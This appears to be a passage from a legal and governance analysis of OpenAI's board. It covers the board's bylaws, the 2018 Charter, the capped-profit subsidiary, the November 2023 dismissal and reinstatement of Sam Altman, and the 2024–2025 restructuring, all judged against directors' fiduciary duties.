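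Under OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, the directors were the only members. Some charities have a separate body of members who elect the board, as the Kirby Foundation did. At OpenAI, joining the board made a person a member, and leaving it ended the membership. As members, the directors had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, to set the board's size at one to seven, and to amend the bylaws. They held elections every year and could remove a director without giving a reason. They also voted on any dissolution, any sale of substantially all the assets and any change to the certificate.

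Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that the first board consisted only of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They think this should have worried people from the start, since both men were busy and had little experience of running nonprofits. By August 2017 the board had a third director, Chris Clark, who was also the charity's president.

A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present could decide. With three directors, two could therefore meet and act for the charity if they agreed. They had to give the third at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, and the board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing. Members could act without a meeting or prior notice if those with enough votes to win at a full meeting signed a written consent. Since the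 members and the directors were the same people, two of the three could have removed the third without telling him first.

The certificate and the bylaws were not fully consistent. Article Seventh of the 2015 certificate provided that the corporation would have no members, and in Delaware a certificate overrides bylaws that conflict with it. Read literally, this left a gap in the power to remove directors, because the bylaws let the board remove a director only if the certificate allowed it, and the certificate had no such provision. The inconsistency probably made little difference, since the same people would have voted either way, but it was careless drafting for an organization whose board had no outside electorate to correct it.

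A self-electing board helps a charity with a contested mission because no donor or investor can threaten a director with removal. Musk's donations of more than $40 million gave him no vote. But a majority that loses interest in the mission can remove the directors who still care about it, and then only an attorney general, or perhaps the removed directors, could go to court. By March 2019 the board had eight members, one more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the directors had presumably raised their own limit.

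### Deals with a director on both sides

Article VII of the bylaws, on conflicts of interest, covered OpenAI's contracts with its directors or officers, with organizations in which they had a financial interest, and with organizations where they also served as directors or officers. The last category includes directors who also sit on a subsidiary's board, though OpenAI had no subsidiary yet.

Under Article VII, a contract in which a director had a conflict of interest was not void or voidable solely because of the conflict, or solely because that director attended the meeting or voted, if it met one of two conditions. Either the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved the contract in good faith, or the contract was fair to OpenAI when the board approved it. Conflicted directors counted toward the quorum, which matters most when they are the majority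 and have to recuse themselves from a vote.

The conflict-of-interest article in OpenAI's bylaws closely followed section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, a provision for businesses that the court in *Oberly* used as a model for charities. So OpenAI had written into its bylaws roughly what a Delaware court would have applied anyway. The article was more lenient than the rule in *Stern* because it allowed conflicted directors to take part in the decision. A fair contract could stand even if they had outvoted everyone else.

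The word "solely" limited this protection. The provision removed one ground for attacking a contract, but it did not excuse a director who had misled colleagues and could not validate a deal that threatened the charity's purpose. Article VII also required directors and officers to follow any conflict of interest policy the corporation had, but did not specify what the policy should contain.

The bylaws were much stricter about who could serve on the audit committee, which OpenAI had to have in any year when it registered with California's attorney general and took in at least $2 million. They barred staff and anyone with a material financial interest in an entity that did business with OpenAI. For other decisions, the founders relied on disclosure and fairness.

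### The 2018 Charter

The sentence that OpenAI now treats as its mission comes from the OpenAI Charter, a short 2018 statement of principles, not from the 2015 certificate. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it, and promised to use its influence to keep AGI from harming humanity or unduly concentrating power.

Two passages in the OpenAI Charter are directly relevant to directors. The first reads, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Because OpenAI expected to need a lot of money, it also promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could interfere with broad benefit. In the second passage, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

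The Charter by itself added little to the directors' legal duties. An organization cannot create a fiduciary duty by publishing one, and the Charter was not part of the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws. Its promise about conflicts of interest committed OpenAI only to try, and OpenAI left the details of helping a rival to "case-by-case agreements". Directors already owed their duties to a purpose that was supposed to benefit the public. Calling this a duty to humanity did not give any member of the public a right to sue.

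The Charter could still count against a director. A director's belief about what the charity's purpose requires must be reasonable, and a court judging that belief would probably look at what the organization had published about its purpose. A director who argued that OpenAI must win the race no matter what would have to explain why the Charter describes a situation in which the mission requires OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter gained more legal force in 2019, when OpenAI wrote it into contracts.

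### A new purpose in the certificate

OpenAI did not change its legal purpose until two years after the Charter. According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI filed an amended certificate on 23 April 2020 that gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The amended certificate kept the language about private gain.

A director could check whether the charity was carrying out the first purpose, which was mainly the activity of funding AI technology that would benefit the public. The second purpose is a result, so a board could fund excellent research every year and still fail to achieve it if AGI turned out badly for most people.

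Until April 2020, the purpose that legally bound the directors was narrower than the present mission and included the promise about open source. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that the founders adopted the present mission in 2015, which is a fair description of their general aims but not of the directors' legal purpose. The 2017 registration form already referred to advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole.

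The *Petition for Attorney General Action* argued that OpenAI dropped that promise to increase profits, and that money donated before the change, and the products OpenAI developed with it, remained bound to the old purpose. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations. Article Fifth gives this argument some support, because irrevocably dedicating property to a purpose would mean little if the directors could rewrite that purpose whenever they liked. However, the bylaws expressly let the directors vote on changes to the certificate, and the promise, qualified by "when applicable," had never obliged them to release everything. A court might well find that developing AGI for everyone's benefit was close enough to the original purpose. OpenAI replied that its charitable assets had never gone to private ends, and that whether Musk's donations had created an enforceable charitable trust was still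 a matter for litigation.

The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns are a poor guide to these changes, though journalists have often relied on them, because the certificate sets the legal purpose. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) tracks the edits from year to year. The 2018 return dropped a passage about openly sharing plans and capabilities. The return for 2020 still used the old language about digital intelligence, although the certificate had changed that April. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the return for 2024, and quotes a scholar who feared that this would make the boards harder to hold accountable for safety. The deletion may show what OpenAI wanted to emphasize, but it did not alter anyone's duties. It brought the return into line with wording that had been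 in the certificate for four years.

### A subsidiary with the same duty

By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power that advanced AI needed. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's letter to Bonta. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which already employed about 100 people, most of the staff. The nonprofit controlled this limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who put in money or work but did not run the business.

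The people who run a partnership ordinarily owe loyalty to the partners, who usually want a profit. Under that default, the nonprofit's directors would have owed loyalty to both the partners and the nonprofit's mission from the start. But Delaware lets the parties to a partnership or limited liability company rewrite these duties by contract, more freely than it allows in a corporation. When asked at the time why OpenAI had not chosen a public benefit corporation, Greg Brockman said it needed to "custom-write rules", including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit.

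Investors and employees signed agreements under which the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a related company, opens with a similar notice. That company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The company might never make a profit, and it could put all its cash into research without owing its members anything.

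As the May 2025 letter from *Not for Private Gain* explained, the contract made the subsidiary's duties match the nonprofit's, and full management control let the nonprofit's board carry them out. Suppose that in 2021 a director thought a finished model needed six more months of testing, and the subsidiary would lose a large contract because of the delay. She had to ask whether waiting served the mission, both as a director of the charity and as someone directing the subsidiary. In both roles she could consider the lost revenue, because OpenAI needed money to pursue its mission, but she did not have to weigh the investors' returns against the mission. In 2025, the company's directors took on a duty to balance the two.

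For thirteen months, until April 2020, the subsidiary's duty to the Charter did not fully match the nonprofit's purpose, which still dated from 2015. In the Charter, OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but under the nonprofit's certificate, directors still had to seek open-source releases when applicable. Directors had to read the two documents together during this period, though a careful director could probably have reconciled them.

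The mission-first clause mainly gave the nonprofit's directors a strong defense against investors who complained about lost profits. It did not give the public a way to make the directors put the mission first; enforcing that duty was still up to the attorneys general.

### Where money could still divide them

The clause also could not determine how much of the subsidiary should belong to the charity. In 2019 the nonprofit transferred assets to OpenAI LP, and the less it received in return, the more was left for investors and employees. Article Fifth and the law of self-dealing are meant to regulate this kind of deal. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board commissioned an independent valuation, and that the nonprofit received a capped stake worth the assets' fair market value, plus a right to any profits left after everyone else had reached their caps. If the valuation was sound, private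 investors were sharing in the subsidiary's profits and not in the charity's property. The petitioners accepted that the structure was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled it.

OpenAI capped investors' returns to limit how much they could gain by pushing the board toward profit. But the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive $1 billion. Below the cap, an investor had the same reason to want higher profits as an investor in any other startup.

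OpenAI also promised that only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts to investors and employees. This was much stricter than Article VII, which let a conflicted director vote. But someone had to decide when those interests might conflict with the mission, and by the Charter's logic they could conflict in nearly every decision about how fast to build or release a model. The rule also applied only to stakes in the partnership. In March 2019, three of the eight directors worked for OpenAI LP, and the charitable foundation of another, Reid Hoffman, had invested in it.

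Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and later terms between the two gave the directors a decision with even more money at stake. As Fan and Nguyen describe these terms, the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover AGI. The directors' legal duty was to make that decision for humanity's benefit, whatever it cost Microsoft. But deciding that OpenAI had achieved AGI would go against the interests of its largest investor, which also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

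## The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision Microsoft opposed. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. The four believed they were serving OpenAI's mission, but most of the staff thought they were undermining it, so the episode is a good test of what the duties of care, loyalty and obedience require.

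### Five days

The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University center on security and technology. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the document also made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four could remove Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent and then, as the only remaining directors, dismiss Altman from his job.

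OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their work. The announcement contained no examples. The directors wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and insisted in a statement that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

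Fan and Nguyen report that on Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, though four days earlier he had helped make the decision to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board.

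### What the directors knew beforehand

The directors said little at the time, and much of the evidence about their reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors were worried about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

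According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026), Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch, about a year before the dismissal, from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes other incidents. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

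In 2023, Sutskever took his complaints about Altman to the three outside directors. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year but had considered it impossible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Several directors had since left. In a 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he recalled that one of the three, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his complaints. He sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

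McCauley similarly described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior, and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the jury that he did not accept these descriptions and believed he was honest.

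### Was the board careful enough?

Sutskever's memo was a weak basis for dismissing Altman. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had checked very little of what she told him. He wrote, for instance, that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also covered a dispute over whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, but Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through one. He had suggested people for the directors to interview but could not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

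But the directors had other evidence. Toner had found out for herself that Altman's account of the GPT-4 approvals was wrong. The directors had also talked to Murati directly, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. Murati and Sutskever were two of the most senior people at OpenAI, and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on such officers. OpenAI's directors had much more information than the board found grossly negligent in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*.

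The board might also have breached its duty by doing nothing. The Sibley trustees breached theirs by failing to check on their treasurer. A board that has good reason to think its chief executive misleads it cannot keep relying on his reports. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, similarly testified at the trial that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that directors should not tolerate unreliable information from him. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever turned out not to know whether Altman had done so.

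The directors were least prepared for what followed the announcement. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, nearly three times its value in April, and that Altman's departure put the sale at risk. Any director could have asked what staff with that much money at stake would do. The board also needed Murati's support but had not secured it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati would not stay as interim chief executive unless the directors did more to justify the decision, and they thought justifying it to the staff was partly her job.

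A Delaware court would probably have upheld the dismissal. It would have asked whether the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. They had real evidence about whether they could trust Altman, which was the question they thought they were deciding, but much less about whether OpenAI could function without him.

### Conflicting interests

OpenAI's announcement described D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent because they held no equity in OpenAI. They had three of the board's six votes, so they needed Sutskever, who did have a stake, for a majority. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This is poor evidence that money motivated his vote to dismiss Altman, since the dismissal could have made his shares worthless. He did have personal grievances, and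 part of his memo accused Altman of undermining him in favor of another researcher.

Sutskever's stake is a bigger problem for his later vote to reinstate Altman. He testified that he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. That may well be true, but changing sides was also in his financial interest. In 2019 OpenAI had promised that directors with stakes would not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors plainly wanted Altman back, and the directors disagreed about whether the mission required it. If the promise still held, Sutskever had a good reason not to vote on reinstatement.

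D'Angelo ran Quora, a large customer of OpenAI, according to a statement quoted by 9to5Mac (2024). It is hard to see how Quora would have gained from OpenAI's collapse, though a customer might want influence over its supplier.

Critics have paid more attention to Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Her own seat was therefore in some danger when she voted to dismiss Altman. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), the writer Gwern argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. On this view, the directors had to act quickly or lose the ability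 to oversee him at all. But because Toner's vote could protect both the board's independence and her own seat, she cannot easily prove which she cared about more.

On the weekend after the dismissal, the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, did not know which side had suggested it and remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Discussing a handover to a competitor the day after firing the chief executive would look terrible at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's Charter makes it harder to call the talks disloyal in themselves. In the Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was that close, so the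 Charter did not require a merger. Sutskever's testimony contains no evidence that Toner would have gained anything from the deal.

### The investors' complaint

Some investors thought the board had betrayed them. By Monday they were taking legal advice about a lawsuit, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2023). Venture capital firms had bought $300 million of shares that April and feared losing all of it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could at least hire Altman and his staff, but the other investors could not.

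Investors had little chance in court. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and investors had accepted in writing that the mission came before profit. The nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui recalled in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that there was "nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor".

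Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said that even if investors had found a way to sue, they would have had a "weak case", because directors have wide latitude over business decisions, including ones that backfire. Apple's directors, for example, who did owe duties to stockholders, forced out Steve Jobs in the 1980s.

The directors still had to consider investors, because OpenAI needed a great deal of money to pursue its mission. A careful director had to ask whether anyone would invest again if the board dismissed Altman. But she had to judge that risk by its effect on the mission, and she could decide that the dismissal justified losing investment.

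### Could the mission justify losing the company?

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. According to Toner, an OpenAI lawyer also warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign and the company collapsed (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She took this as an attempt to intimidate her.

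Toner's answer stated the law better than the lawyer's warning did. The company was only a means to the charity's purpose. If it had been on course to build something disastrous, its directors could have been obliged to stop it, even if the company would not survive. The agreements that investors signed allowed for this. No rule requires a charity's director to resign because her decision endangered a subsidiary. Even Sutskever, who thought Toner was wrong that weekend, could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

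The board had not found that OpenAI was about to build anything disastrous, and Toner said that the dismissal was about trust and was meant to strengthen OpenAI. By Monday, it was clear that if Altman did not return, OpenAI's work would probably continue at Microsoft rather than stop. Its researchers would work under Altman in a business with no duty to OpenAI's mission and no charity in control, while the nonprofit would keep full authority over a company with hardly any staff. It is hard to think of a good reason why a director who wanted AGI to benefit humanity would have preferred this to taking Altman back.

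*Oberly* supports the same conclusion, because the special duty it describes covers a charity's property as well as its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, so nearly everything it could do for the mission depended on the company. The directors would have needed the kind of evidence that the Manhattan hospital's board lacked when it decided to sell before they could let the company lose its staff. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If that was accurate, they were neglecting something the duty of obedience required them to consider.

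It probably was not true of all of them, because D'Angelo was negotiating a new board and the others soon agreed to leave. The directors also had some reason to hold out longer. Employees with shares to sell had a financial reason to want Altman back, and giving in would show future chief executives that a threatened walkout works. That harm to the mission was real, but it was uncertain and further off than the resignations, which were a few days away.

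### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an independent review, and the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the former directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. It found that they had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that they had acted within their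 "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Both halves of that conclusion can be true, since most dismissals of chief executives are neither forbidden nor required, but together they do not clear Altman. The summary does not include a finding on whether he had misled the board, which was the directors' main charge against him. The issues of trust and safety also overlap, since Toner thought Altman had misreported, among other things, which GPT-4 features had passed a safety review.

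The committee was also in an awkward position. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that the old board had been right would have called that deal into question. The employees' letter had asked for Taylor by name. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. The full board later endorsed Altman's return and expressed full confidence in him and Brockman.

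Altman rejoined the board that day. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined too. All three had sat on the boards of large companies, experience that Sutskever thought the old board did not have. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified to a worry that directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' background in safety.

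OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict of interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. The hotline was probably the most useful response to the November events. Sutskever had used disappearing emails because he feared leaks, and directors who learn of complaints earlier and from more people can rely less on one executive's screenshots. None of the announced changes would have stopped staff from leaving.

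### A power that depended on other people

In June 2023 Altman had offered the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI. "The board can fire me," he said, "and I think that's important." Legally he was right, since no investor or employee had a vote and no court had to approve. But the directors' authority covered only OpenAI's own offices and contracts. They could not make anyone work for Shear or prevent Microsoft from offering everyone a job. They were part-time, and the charity had little money of its own to hold out with.

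The directors' duties made them more vulnerable to the employees' threat. A board indifferent to the company's fate could have ignored the letter, but these directors were supposed to protect the charity's means of pursuing its mission. Anyone who could credibly threaten to take those means away therefore had a strong argument that duty required the directors to give in. The employees made that argument when they wrote that the board had "undermined our mission and company".

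Better preparation might have changed the outcome. The directors could have made a mass resignation less likely by finding a successor willing to defend the decision, checking evidence they could show the staff, and getting some idea of what Microsoft would do. Instead, they asked hundreds of people to accept Altman's removal based on one vague sentence. Three of the four directors who signed the document lost their seats, and Altman rejoined the board in less than four months.

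## The board's decision to restructure, December 2024 to October 2025

Within a year of Altman's return, the new directors were considering whether the charity should control the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that news broke in September 2024 of Altman's plan to end that control and take billions of dollars in equity. In December, OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would end the charity's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October, the board voted unanimously for terms that left the charity with some of its control and 26% of the stock.

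### What directors must be able to defend

A charity's directors may sell its assets or give up its rights, but they must be able to defend the purpose, the price and how they decided. By the standards of *Oberly*, no price can justify a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose, and if most directors have a conflict of interest, they must prove that the price and the process were fair.

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete from the day the deal closed, reports that legal experts thought OpenAI had to prove that restructuring would advance its mission. Delaware law is less strict. Directors without a conflict of interest can act on a reasonable belief that a deal serves the nonprofit's purpose, and an attorney general who disagrees has to sue. In practice, OpenAI's directors had to persuade two attorneys general not to sue.

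### The December plan

Under the plan of 27 December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The charity would hire its own staff and fund projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the charity would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Press reports in January 2025 put the charity's planned stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation and 9% of the valuation it was then seeking from investors.

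The directors would have struggled to show that this plan served the charity's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Grants to schools and hospitals are charitable, but they do little to advance that purpose, and the charity would have given up its best means of influencing how a leading developer builds AGI. The Manhattan hospital's directors attempted a similar swap by trying to sell the hospital to pay for clinics.

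OpenAI answered that it might not remain a leading developer without a new structure. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, it said that many potential investors had declined to invest because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. Controlling a company that had fallen far behind would do little for the mission, so a director could reasonably give up something to avoid that.

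But OpenAI had created part of this pressure itself. A federal deadline forced the Kirby charity to sell its shares, whereas OpenAI had agreed to its investors' conditions while its own charity's board controlled it. According to Obsolete, $26.6 billion of investors' money depended on the restructuring. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago professor quoted in the same article, doubted that capping returns at 100 times an investment did much to limit fundraising. The need for money was also a better argument for offering investors ordinary shares than for ending the charity's control. In the final deal, investors accepted the shares and left the charity with the power to choose the company's board.

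### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

In February 2025 a group led by xAI, Musk's AI company, made a formal offer to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion. Six months earlier, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Taylor later testified that an offer from for-profit investors seemed "contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). The board rejected the bid because it did not think one person should control the mission, according to Lopatto's courtroom reporting (2026).

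Taylor had faced Musk as a buyer before, when he chaired Twitter's board during Musk's 2022 purchase of the company (Meyer, 2025, *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*). Twitter's directors had to judge that offer mainly by what stockholders would receive. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors may refuse any price if they think the buyer would serve its purpose badly. OpenAI's directors had a good reason to refuse, since OpenAI had promised in its Charter to keep AGI from unduly concentrating power.

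Musk's bid made the price the board was considering harder to defend. A court comparing the December plan with the charity's next best alternative would have found an offer more than three times the reported $30 billion. The directors could reject the bid and keep control, but they could not easily reject it and then give up control to other investors for a third as much.

The directors could have argued that Musk's bid was not genuine. His lawyers had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, and OpenAI later called it a sham. But a rival with hostile motives can still be willing to pay, so the directors would have needed their own evidence of what control was worth to show that $30 billion was fair.

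On 17 February the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly to fend off a takeover. Not For Private Gain later warned that if most of the charity's directors were loyal mainly to the company, such rights would chiefly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The rights the charity eventually received can protect both the mission and the directors from investors.

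### The petitions and the reversal

In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* of 9 April, the coalition asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and move them to charities independent of OpenAI. California had required something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became businesses. The open letter of 17 April asked both attorneys general to keep the charity in control.

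OpenAI announced on 5 May that the charity would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI told Bonta that the board had decided after serious deliberation and consultation with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. Directors do not breach their duties by listening to a regulator. Still, OpenAI's directors had been ready to give up the charity's control four months earlier, so they probably would not have kept it without outside pressure.

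A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that OpenAI had promised "control" without defining it. According to press reports, OpenAI had not decided whether the charity could fire the company's directors. The group quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion describing stockholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form." It asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that would put the mission above every other interest. OpenAI eventually accepted such a clause, but only for safety and security.

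Two law firms, Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, signed OpenAI's reply to the coalition on 15 May. They wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the charity's control. But OpenAI was still proposing this when the coalition wrote its petition, 26 days before OpenAI changed the plan. The lawyers' answer to the comparison with health providers was better, because those cases relied on a statute that covers only health facilities. They also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, where a charity controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But Mozilla's charity owns the whole company, so it does not have to share profits with outside investors.

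The lawyers' main claim was that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind." If so, the charity did not need to be paid for losing control. But OpenAI wrote in its own letter that the charity would exchange its economic interests in the old company for stock in the new one. Any value the charity did not receive in that exchange would go to investors and employees. Whatever OpenAI called the transaction, the directors still had to get a fair price.

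In September OpenAI announced that the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion and that Microsoft had tentatively agreed to the plan (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI's nonprofit parent set to receive $100B+ stake in for-profit arm*, 2025). The next day the consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the plan. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, co-president Robert Weissman called the charity little more than a "rubber stamp" for the company. If the attorneys general allowed the deal, he wanted them to direct the payment to independent charities. After the closing he called the charity's control "illusory," arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board had tried to do so in November 2023 by firing chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which somewhat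 supports Weissman's point.

OpenAI's critics made demands that the board could not have met together. Not For Private Gain called for a stronger charity inside OpenAI, while Public Citizen and the coalition wanted the charity's wealth taken out of its directors' control. An independent charity would have been freer to spend the money on research that embarrassed OpenAI, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

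### Who acted for the charity?

The charity's board had nine directors in October 2025. Altman had the clearest conflict, because he ran the company and needed its investors' money. Obsolete reports that a watchdog project, The OpenAI Files, identified potential conflicts for Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. Each ran a business that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its commercial activity. Fidji Simo had been on the board for most of the planning. She left in May 2025 to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications, a move OpenAI announced two days after the reversal.

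Critics had not identified any conflicts for Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman or Summers. Even if all four remaining directors had conflicts serious enough to matter legally, these five made up a majority. A Delaware court would therefore probably have applied the business judgment rule, as long as the five were well informed and the others had not misled them.

It is less clear that anyone bargained for the charity alone. OpenAI says that "independent financial advisors" advised the charity's board and that the vote was unanimous. It does not name the advisers, and it does not mention a committee of directors without conflicts, a law firm that represented only the charity, or a recusal by Altman. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California agreement on the charity's behalf. In the Kirby case, it was enough for the charity's directors to have only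 the family lawyer, but the court could see that he had argued for a higher price and got one. OpenAI has published no comparable evidence of bargaining on the charity's behalf.

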